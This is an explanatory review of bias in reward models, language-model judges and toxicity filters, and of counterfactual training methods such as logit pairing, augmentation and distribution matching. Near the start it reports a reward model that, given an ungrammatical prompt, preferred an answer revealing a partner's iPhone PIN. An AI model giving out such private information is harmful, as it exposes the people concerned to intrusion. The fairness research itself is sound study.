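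Small changes in grammar could reverse a safety judgment. Given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. Given "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave the PIN.

Mire and colleagues also checked whether reward models simply score African American Language lower. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, only six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, while nine scored African American Language higher.

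The two datasets give different results, and each has a weakness that could explain why. The translation rules also change spelling, and speakers of the dialect had earlier rated such translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd spelling as well as dialect. Adding the same number of random misspellings to the mainstream version would help separate the two effects. The human-written pairs avoid this problem but are mainly social media posts, which the models had to score without a prompt. The results are good evidence that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar English, and weaker evidence that they penalise this dialect in particular.

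A third finding is that when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream reply higher than a reply in the same dialect. Whether this counts as bias depends on values, because some users may prefer the mainstream reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A tester should probably record this case as "undecided" until the people affected have had a say.

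### Identity statements in reward models

A more direct test is to state the group outright. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an answer and had a reward model choose between the two versions. The versions were otherwise identical, so an unbiased model should choose each half the time.

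They trained the reward models themselves, using public datasets of human preferences. One model, based on Llama 2 7B, learned from upvotes on a legal advice forum. It chose the "woman" version over the "man" version 90% of the time, and over a version with no statement 99% of the time. It also chose "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time.

These win rates exaggerate the practical effect. A win rate counts every win equally, so a tiny but consistent bonus can produce 90% when the answers are otherwise identical. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second test with two different answers, one of which people had preferred. Without any statements, the model picked the preferred answer 79% of the time. With "I am a man" on the preferred answer and "I am a woman" on the other, it picked the preferred answer 70% of the time. The quality of the answers usually mattered more than the statement.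 On a forum about human resources, however, the same statements reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

The bias seems to come mainly from the preference data. Before this training, the underlying language models differed in their preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the forum data, they all favoured "woman", and mostly favoured "black". Models trained on a different dataset, with machine-written answers, preferred no statement at all and tended to choose "white" over "black". A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the bias from general knowledge about prejudice and has to test each reward model separately.

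Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely begin an answer by stating their sex or race, so the test measures how sensitive a reward model is to such statements, not how often it is unfair in use. The test also doesn't cover bias triggered by dialect. The forum-trained models favoured the words "I am black", while many of the models that Mire and colleagues tested gave lower scores to text resembling the speech of Black Americans. The two studies used different models, but the contrast supports testing group words and dialect separately.

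### Language-model judges that grade people

Some contact centres now use language models to grade their employees' calls, with questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The scores can affect pay and promotion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells software for contact centres.

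They varied 13 things in three categories:

- **Identity:** the employee's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability.
- **Context:** information from outside the call, such as past scores, seniority or earlier coaching notes.
- **Style:** how direct, polite, formal or empathetic the employee sounded.

The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, depending on the model. More accurate models were not reliably fairer, so a company can't choose a fair judge by accuracy alone. Changing the employee's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0% of verdicts on average. Adding linguistic cues as well, such as a few words of Spanish, raised the flip rate to 9.7%. Information about past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

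Some of these flips are better evidence of unfairness than others. One question is whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern, and a transcript with much more empathy may deserve a different answer. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues argue that both versions are professional and should get the same verdict, but some of these look like asymmetric pairs. The identity results are more convincing, but the example of a gender change replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the apparent ethnicity. The flip rates also don't show which employees lose out.

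Flip rates like these also need to be compared with flip rates on repeated identical inputs. *Justice or Prejudice?*, a 2025 conference paper by Ye, Wang and colleagues, includes this comparison in its testing framework, CALM. The framework measures how often a judge's choice stays the same when answers are altered in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, and how often it stays the same when the judge is given the original twice. CALM covers 12 kinds of bias, but only one concerns social identity. Most of the others concern things like the order or length of the answers, so a good overall result is little evidence about bias involving race or sex.

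### Checkers of fairness

Many developers use automated methods to decide which language model is least biased. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models with three such methods, covering the same nationalities and genders each time:

1. The first method used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and scored each model on its share of correct answers.
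2. The second sent each model about 350 loaded questions per category, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and had Llama 3.1 70B rate the answers for bias.
3. The third changed the nationality or gender in a prompt and used a sentiment classifier to compare how positive the model's responses were.

The rankings changed a great deal between methods. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second according to the language-model judge and third on sentiment. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first according to the judge and last on sentiment. A company could therefore pick a different "fairest" model depending on which method it used.

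Some individual scores were also odd. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered, "They are competitive." The judge gave this 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama model's longer answer about historical, social and psychological factors received a 5, which counted as biased. If anything, the short answer accepts the stereotype more readily.

This doesn't prove that any of the three methods is biased, because they measure different things. A model can be bad at multiple-choice questions without treating nationalities differently. With only five models, a two-place difference in ranking may also reflect a small difference in score, and the researchers compared the rankings by eye. Llama 3.1 70B was both the judge and one of the five models, which is an obvious conflict. The study's biggest gap is the lack of human labels for the answers. Without them, it can show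 that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

People usually validate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts and reporting how often the two agree. This is much better than no validation, but it can miss the bias that matters here.

The company's toxicity filter would match correct human labels on 96.2% of the answers to group A and 90.8% of the answers to group B. If group B made up a tenth of the validation sample, overall agreement would be 95.7%. Most teams would be very happy with that figure, even though the filter wrongly flags harmless answers to group B four times as often as those to group A.

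Reporting agreement separately for each group helps, but it still isn't enough. Consider another filter, again with 1,000 answers per group and 100 harmful ones in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Reported rate of harm | 7% | 13% |

The filter agrees with people equally often for both groups, but it makes group B look almost twice as bad because it errs in opposite directions for the two groups. Agreement is even less useful when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a filter that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time.

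OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), partly checked the language model it used as a judge. The researchers compared answers to users with different names, and the model judged whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, a gap that a single combined figure would have hidden. Readers still can't tell from the separate figures whether the judge misses stereotypes or flags ones that aren't there, errors that would push the study's results in opposite directions.

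### What happens when one checker becomes the standard

The field has relied on one checker, Perspective API, without being able to inspect it. Papers have used it to filter training data or evaluate language models, and Hartmann and colleagues found 50 others in which social scientists used it to measure online discussion.

The results in all these papers depended partly on when the researchers ran the tool, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of the 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark changed. Validating the old version by group would not have shown how the new version treated those groups.

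Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure biases like this one, but they often couldn't explain them because Jigsaw did not publish enough about its annotators and training data.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which lets researchers recheck some old results. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new counterfactual pair, so biases that testers haven't yet looked for will be much harder to find.

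Any replacement for Perspective also needs validation. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from Jigsaw's own data, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its default name can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible, but even a small change to the operator's written policy effectively creates a new checker.

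### Validating a checker by group

Before using a checker's scores to compare groups, a team can do the following:

1. **Fix what it is testing.** Write down what the checker is supposed to detect, which groups matter, and the exact model version, prompt and threshold. If the supplier can change the model without notice, save a set of test inputs and rerun them regularly.
2. **Sample the right texts.** Draw texts at random from the material the checker will actually score, separately for each group. Include texts that it did not flag, since otherwise there is no way to find the harm it misses.
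3. **Get independent labels.** Have several people label each text without seeing the checker's verdict. Some of them should know the dialect or belong to the group concerned. Keep a record of the texts on which they disagree, because a majority vote can hide a disagreement between groups.
4. **Calculate both error rates for each group.** Report the false positive rate and the true positive rate with margins of error. Overall agreement can go alongside them but can't replace them.
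5. **Run counterfactual pairs.** Change group words, names and dialect separately, and also run identical inputs twice. The pairs help to show which signal is behind any difference in error rates.
6. **Decide what the scores can support.** If the error rates differ by enough to explain the gap the team hopes to measure, the team should fix the checker, have people label the texts instead, or correct the reported rates.
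7. **Repeat the validation** whenever the model, prompt, threshold or type of text changes.

The fourth step needs more labels than people often expect. With 50 harmless texts from group B, a measured false positive rate of 8% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the team could not distinguish it from group A's 2%. With 300 harmless texts per group, the margins are about 3 points for group B and 1.6 for group A, small enough to tell the two rates apart. True positive rates are harder to measure because harmful texts are rarer. If 10% of texts are harmful, the team has to label about 1,000 per group to find 100 harmful ones.

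The correction in the sixth step comes from rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For group A, this gives (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 10%. For group B, it gives (0.152 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08) = 10%, so the false gap disappears. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If the team had measured group B's false positive rate as 5% instead of 8%, the corrected figure would be 13.6%, and much of the false gap would remain. The correction also applies only to the totals. The filter would still flag 72 harmless answers to group B, so a team that uses it to block answers or choose training data has to change the filter itself.

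## Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers who need to change the filter itself can retrain it on counterfactual pairs. Garg and colleagues compared three ways to do this: blindness, counterfactual augmentation and counterfactual logit pairing. All three start from a list of group words.

### How the three methods work

Blindness replaces every word on the list with a single token, IDENTITY. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so the classifier has to give them the same score. The operator must make the same replacement in every comment the finished classifier scores. Equal scores are guaranteed only for comments that differ solely in listed words. "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement, because "church" and "temple" remain.

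Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original comments and adds copies to the training data with the group word changed. If human raters marked "Some people are gay" as non-toxic, the developer adds copies such as "Some people are straight" and "Some people are Muslim", also labeled "non-toxic". This makes the group words less predictive of the label. However, the loss does not compare the classifier's scores for the original and its copies, so the gap between those scores shrinks only as a side effect.

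Counterfactual logit pairing puts the difference into the loss. Let g(x) be the raw score of comment x, f(x) the resulting probability, y the label, J the prediction loss and x′ a copy of x with a different group word. Training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A comment can have dozens of possible copies, so Garg and colleagues drew one at random for each comment during training.

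Suppose a filter gives "Some people are gay" a logit of 2.0 and "Some people are straight" a logit of −1.0, and the training data contain the first sentence with the label "non-toxic". The filter's probability of "toxic" for that sentence is 0.881, so the prediction loss is −ln(1 − 0.881) = 2.13. The logits are 3.0 apart, so the penalty is 3.0λ. The total loss is 2.28 at λ = 0.05 and 5.13 at λ = 1. Augmentation would instead add the second sentence's own prediction loss, 0.31, for a total of 2.44.

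Training can close the gap of 3.0 by lowering the first logit or raising the second. The penalty does both, with a gradient of magnitude λ on each logit. The prediction loss also lowers the first logit, with a gradient of magnitude 0.88 at that point. At λ = 0.05 the prediction loss has a much larger gradient than the penalty, and at λ = 1 the penalty's is slightly larger. The copy has no prediction loss of its own, so nothing in this pair keeps its score from rising, and the classifier can end up rating "Some people are straight" as more toxic than before.

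The penalty doesn't use the label. TensorFlow's *counterfactual logit pairing* (2023), a blog post on Google's version of the method, points out that developers can therefore apply it to unlabelled text too. However, a classifier can bring the penalty to zero by giving every comment the same score, whether or not the comment is abusive, and only the prediction loss counteracts this.

### The first experiment

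Garg and colleagues used a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments to train small convolutional networks, an older kind of neural network that detects short patterns of words. They used 35 group words in training and held back 12 others and three two-word terms. They measured the counterfactual gap on short, harmless comments from another forum and on template sentences. Each figure below is an average over ten training runs.

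| Method | Gap, trained words | Gap, held-out words | Gap, harmless templates | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
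| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The last two columns measure group fairness. The true negative gap is the average difference between two group words in the share of harmless comments the filter lets through. The true positive gap is the same average for the share of toxic comments it catches.

Pairing almost eliminated the gap for the trained words, while augmentation reduced it by only about a tenth and widened it on the harmless templates. No method helped much with the held-out words, where the largest drop was from 0.091 to 0.076. If a developer leaves a group out of the training words, most of the bias against it will probably remain.

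The gap can also be zero when both scores are wrong. The uncorrected filter gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Blindness gave both 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 the filter would now flag two harmless sentences instead of one. The IDENTITY token had acquired the association with toxicity of the words it replaced, and scored 0.54 by itself. Pairing with λ = 5 gave both sentences 0.14, so neither would be flagged, although the second sentence's score rose, as the worked example suggests it could. Augmentation only lowered the score of "Some people are gay" to 0.82.

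Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But Garg and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia comments, which mention groups less often than the comments from the other forum. Among comments that do mention a group, the methods that reduced the gap most let more harmless comments through but also missed more toxic ones. Differences between groups also shrank for harmless comments but grew for toxic ones. At λ = 5, the true negative gap halved and the true positive gap rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

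The λ = 5 filter missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected filter had caught, and caught 20 that the uncorrected filter had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric pairs, meaning that the comment was toxic partly because of the group it named. A filter that ignores group words will miss some of those. These 27 comments are only about a third of the loss, though Garg and colleagues call them "a large chunk" of it. The other 56 look like a plain loss of accuracy.

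The weakest setting, λ = 0.05, may be the most useful. It halved the gap for trained words and slightly improved both group measures.

### A replication with a higher price

Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues repeated the experiment at Carleton College in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*. The comments from the second forum are private, so the team used the public Civil Comments dataset instead. They also had to choose many details of the network because the original paper leaves them out.

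| Method | Gap, trained words | Gap, held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

Augmentation worked far better here than in the original, probably because of the number of copies. Zeng and colleagues added every possible copy of each comment, which meant 34 copies for a comment with one trained group word. When they added a single random copy instead, the gap for trained words fell only to 0.056, much closer to the original result. Garg and colleagues don't specify how many copies they used.

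Pairing with λ = 5 also reduced the gap on held-out words from 0.175 to 0.035, but it did so by making the filter call most comments non-toxic. As λ rose, the share of toxic comments the filter caught fell much more sharply than in the original experiment.

The team suspects that its choice of data made this worse, since filters often do badly on Civil Comments when the groups in the training and test data differ, but it still questions whether pairing works on whatever dataset a developer might have. A developer who chooses λ by the gap alone would pick the worst filter in this table, so the true positive rate has to be part of the decision.

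### Keeping some pairs apart

Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but this didn't work. The gap on toxic comments, where many pairs deserve different scores, still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as with ordinary pairing.

This happened because the network represents each word as a list of numbers, and pairing made the lists for different group words almost the same. On a measure where 1 means two lists point in the same direction, the average similarity between group words rose from 0.25 to 0.87 with ordinary pairing and to 0.81 with the restricted version. Once the network can barely distinguish "gay" from "straight", it can't treat "gay" as an insult in comments that use it as one.

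*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) selects pairs differently, using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely each sentence is. It keeps a counterfactual copy only if the copy is at least as likely as the original. For example, GPT-2 should assign a lower likelihood to a sentence about terrorism when another group replaces "Muslims", so the pair is excluded and the classifier can still learn that the sentence targets Muslims. The method deliberately uses the stereotypes GPT-2 has learned to recognise stereotypes in hate speech.

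They trained BERT on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two websites with a lot of hate speech. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. The gap here is measured in logits on neutral templates, so it can't be compared with the probabilities above.

| Training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Gap, Gab | Gap, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.3 | 78.5 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
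| Blindness | 71.2 | 70.9 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| Pairing on all non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Pairing on likely copies only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Choosing the pairs more carefully therefore cut the gap by more than half without reducing accuracy. Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Blindness should give a gap of zero on listed words, but the table shows the same gaps for it as for uncorrected BERT, so the researchers may not have replaced the words in the test sentences. When three of the authors judged which of two copies better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, their choices matched GPT-2's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

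It also isn't clear that the method preserves score differences within asymmetric pairs. On a separate set of stereotypical sentences, the gap fell from 2.22 to 0.75 for the Gab classifier and from 0.96 to 0.42 for the Stormfront classifier. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but their reason for filtering was that such sentences can deserve different scores for different groups. A classifier that preserved those differences would presumably have kept more of the gap.

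A more direct remedy is to train asymmetric pairs to stay apart. *PACT* (2026) proposes a loss for pairs of inputs in which one changed fact should change the answer. For a toxicity filter with one logit, let x₁ be the member that should score higher and x₂ the other. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(m − d)), where d = g(x₁) − g(x₂)

The developer chooses the margin m. With m = 2, a filter that gives "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same logit has a loss of 2.13. If the first sentence's logit is 3 higher, the loss falls to 0.31. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the filter can't reduce it by giving a higher score to every sentence that starts with "That's so". A developer could combine this loss with logit pairing, using logit pairing for symmetric pairs and this loss for asymmetric ones. *PACT* concerns policy decisions rather than social groups, so the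 combination would need to be tested separately.

Google's toolkit includes logit pairing as a ready-made component, and TensorFlow's guide, *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, describes when developers shouldn't use it. The method makes no sense if a group word is a legitimate reason for a different output, as in a classifier that detects which group a text is about. It is less worthwhile if the unwanted correlation doesn't harm users. The guide also warns against using it for predictions about individuals by changing a person's recorded identity. Pairing can change how well the classifier works for each group, as the true positive gaps in Garg and colleagues' experiment show, so developers should check group error rates separately.

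### When augmentation backfires

Some developers use a different kind of augmentation, in which the edit is supposed to change the label. An editor changes a sexist tweet as little as possible to make it harmless, then adds the result to the training data as "non-sexist". This is meant to teach the classifier what makes the tweet sexist. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers trained this way wrongly flag harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

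Neither of the two test sets contains edited examples. One consists of real posts with gendered or identity words, and the other is HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate speech classifiers. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Task and test set | Harmless posts flagged, original data | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Harmful posts missed, original data | Harmful posts missed, with edits |
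|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

The false positive rate rose in three of the four tests, and more than doubled for sexism in real posts. It also rose in all four tests of logistic regression. Edits to identity words usually did the most harm. If an editor makes a sexist tweet harmless by removing the word "women", the classifier learns from the pair to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. Mixing these edits with others, such as adding a negation, reduced the harm. The exception in the last row may also be due to the variety of edits, since the improved classifier learned to classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

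Part of the increase may simply come from the classifiers trained on edits flagging more posts of every kind, which would also explain why they missed fewer harmful posts. The uncorrected logistic regression wrongly flagged only 12% of harmless real posts in the hate speech test, but it missed 93% of the hateful ones. Comparing the classifiers at thresholds that catch the same share of harmful posts would show how much of the extra bias remains.

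Developers now make label-changing pairs for language-model judges as well. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one language model rewrites an answer that passes a criterion so that it should fail, or the reverse. A second model checks the pair in both orders before a small judge trains on it. Sen and colleagues' results are a good reason to test such a judge on harmless answers that mention identity groups.

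Augmentation with unchanged labels causes a different problem. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) retrained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. They made between 15,175 and 49,104 copies, depending on the method, from 2,649 posts that mentioned a social group. They tested the classifiers on short templates such as "hug …" and "destroy …", filled with 85 group terms.

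On harmless templates, the flip rate fell from 36% to about 1% or less with all four methods. On toxic templates, it rose from 11% to between 20% and 32%. So the classifier learned not to flag sentences with "hug", whoever the object was, but became less consistent on sentences with "destroy". The average over both kinds still fell from 24% to between 10% and 16%, so a team that reported only this average would miss the increase on toxic templates.

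Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies introduced new biases. Their accuracy figures suggest another possible reason. The original classifier caught 91% of offensive posts, but only 63% of the posts it flagged were offensive (its precision). After retraining, it caught about 80%, with a precision of 76 to 79%. A classifier that flags almost everything unpleasant will seldom change its decision on a toxic template when the group word changes. Once it becomes more selective, those sentences move closer to the threshold, and a small effect from the group word can change the decision.

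False positives fell here, whereas Sen and colleagues found that they rose. The general warning still holds, since performance improved on one kind of text but declined on another. But differences between groups shrank, and the largest violation of equalized odds fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36.

The quality of the copies matters, but better-written copies don't guarantee a fairer classifier. The Dutch copies written by a language model were more grammatical than those chosen by sentence likelihood, yet the likelihood method gave the best fairness results. It also produced more than twice as many copies, which could explain its advantage. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for gender. Swapping the pronouns cut the difference in accuracy between men and women from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. Copies written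 by a language model cut it to 1.9 but gave better overall accuracy.

Bad counterfactual copies can reduce accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), a study of topic classification in many languages, adding examples from one weaker generator lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on another. Examples from a better generator raised accuracy on both. The study did not measure group bias.

Word swaps can also damage a language model's general language ability, because they add unnatural sentences to the training data. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to prevent this. The researchers swap the gender words, have Llama 3 8B rewrite the result with more context, and discard the examples whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller model, for instance the most uncertain 30%.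 They report less bias and no loss of language ability in five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 1B. However, a rewrite can change more than gender, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better pairs from that of better text.

### Safety filters and language models

Unlike the small networks of 2019, current safety filters are themselves language models. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) applied a method closely related to logit pairing to six of these filters, two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They used paraphrases instead of group swaps, so their study tests the training method but not its effect on group bias. The filters need this training because they can score similar refusals very differently. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41.

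For each set of n paraphrases with safety scores pᵢ, the training penalises the distance from a common target p̂:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the average score as the target, the obvious choice, produced some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upwards until the filters leaned towards calling everything safe. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about 0.7% for the larger filters and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Essentially the same thing happened to the λ = 5 filter at Carleton, which was a much less capable type of model.

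Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target according to how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, they use the 25th percentile, which falls among the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, they use the 75th. Otherwise they use the 40th, which is slightly cautious. With this target, the average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy rose for five of the six filters and barely changed for the sixth.

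They also claim that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal or pirate language, but their figures are mixed. Flips became rarer among answers that Granite Guardian had confidently classified as unsafe, but rose from 19% to 27% among those it had confidently classified as safe. Similarly, in the tests on held-out group words, training on one set of changes gave little protection against others.

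Models that write free text are harder to train this way, because two good answers can use entirely different words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests several solutions on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race. The team first trained the model on text with no references to people, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the bias, and the team tested whether a penalty on pairs could stop that.

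The nearest equivalent to logit pairing penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In longer answers, the two responses began similarly but then diverged, and the model inserted short remarks about the person's group. Testing only on fixed-choice questions would have made the problem look mostly solved.

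The best method for longer answers compares rewards instead of words. Suppose the model answers the same prompt twice, once about a woman and once about a man. The procedure changes the gendered words in the answers to the male prompt, such as "he" to "she", and a reward model scores both sets of answers under the female prompt. The procedure then does the reverse for the male prompt. The penalty is the sum, over the two prompts, of half the squared difference between the two sets' average rewards. Because each comparison uses a single prompt, any flat bonus the reward model gives to one group cancels out. Harmless differences in wording do not add to the penalty unless they change the reward.

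This method scored highest when three language-model judges rated the answers for differences in advice, tone, assumed ability and unwanted comments about identity. On prompts that mention no group, it improved helpfulness about as much as ordinary training did. But every method only slowed the growth of bias, so the model still ended up more biased than it started. This newer result is less favourable than the near-zero gaps Garg and colleagues found, but their task was much easier.

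Removing words that identify a person's group has become less effective as models have become more capable, because they are better at guessing the missing words. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models CVs without names or other direct identifiers. They wrote 100 neutral CVs suited to the jobs and made 4,000 variants that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders through languages, hobbies, volunteering and similar details. The models could infer the group from these details and favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking for an explanation may have made the bias worse. Removing the hobbies too would discard information that some employers consider relevant.

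*COFT* (2026) makes a language model partly blind to group words without retraining it. The model processes the original prompt alongside a copy with those words masked, and the method blends the two sets of logits before choosing each word. It accepts only words that are reasonably likely under both versions. Blending lets the model make some use of group words where they matter, but the masked copy still contains every hobby and language that Tan and colleagues' models learned from.

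### Training without pairs

Good counterfactual pairs are sometimes impossible to write, for example when the attribute affects a text's whole tone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that developers who have ordinary texts with the attribute recorded can instead penalise the classifier for treating groups of texts differently, but that the right penalty depends on how the data were generated.

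In some datasets, the label causes the text. A film critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. In others, the text causes the label, as when readers see a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. Let Z be the attribute that shouldn't matter, such as the film's genre, and let Y be the label. Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier whose output never changes with Z must satisfy one of these conditions:

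- If the label causes the text, the scores must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. For a social group, this is equalized odds.
- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links Z and Y, the scores must be independent of Z overall. This is demographic parity.

In another case, the text causes the label, but Z and Y are linked only because of how someone selected the data. If that link gives the classifier no real information about the label, the first condition applies again.

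The developer adds a penalty for violating the appropriate condition. The marginal penalty measures the distance between the score distributions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures that distance separately for each label and adds the results. Both penalties compare whole distributions, so neither needs counterfactual pairs.

In one experiment, researchers added a hidden mark, linked to the rating, to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews. The rating causes the review text, so under the theory, the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, the flip rate when the researchers changed the mark fell to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with a large loss of accuracy.

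On real reviews, the marginal penalty was the wrong one to use, and it made the classifier more sensitive to sentiment words such as "great" and "terrible". The classifier was supposed to recognise clothing reviews, regardless of whether they were positive. The researchers chose the data so that about 70% of negative reviews but only 30% of positive ones were for clothing, so a perfect classifier would give negative reviews a higher average score. The marginal penalty penalises this difference, and the classifier can remove it by using sentiment words to shift the scores until the averages match. This probably explains the increased sensitivity.

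Even with the right penalty, a classifier may depend on Z. Every classifier that ignores Z satisfies the condition, but some that use Z can satisfy it too, so the developer still needs some counterfactual pairs for testing.

Raters for a toxicity filter read a comment before they label it, so the text causes the label. The right penalty then depends on why group words and toxicity occur together in the data. If some forums discuss a group more and attract more abuse, the forum is a common cause and the marginal penalty fits. If someone built the dataset by searching for abuse of particular groups, the link comes from selection and the conditional penalty may fit better. Many datasets probably contain both kinds of link, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

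## Training with group-level penalties and adversaries

The penalties that Veitch and colleagues studied, like several other training objectives, require only ordinary texts with each text's group recorded. These methods compare the classifier's results across whole groups, so they can also reduce bias from a topic correlated with the group, which a word swap doesn't change. However, they don't guarantee anything about individual texts.

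### Matching the scores of two groups

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, describe MinDiff, a Google method that penalises differences between two groups' scores. Training minimises

L(f(X), Y) + λ × MMD(f(X₀), f(X₁) | Y = 0)

Here L is the prediction loss, and f(X₀) and f(X₁) are the scores for the two groups. The condition Y = 0 restricts the penalty to examples with the negative label, such as harmless comments. If harmless comments about both groups have the same distribution of scores, the false positive rates are equal at every threshold. Equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates, so it needs a second penalty for Y = 1.

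MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the scores two at a time. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups:

MMD = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b), where k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/l²)

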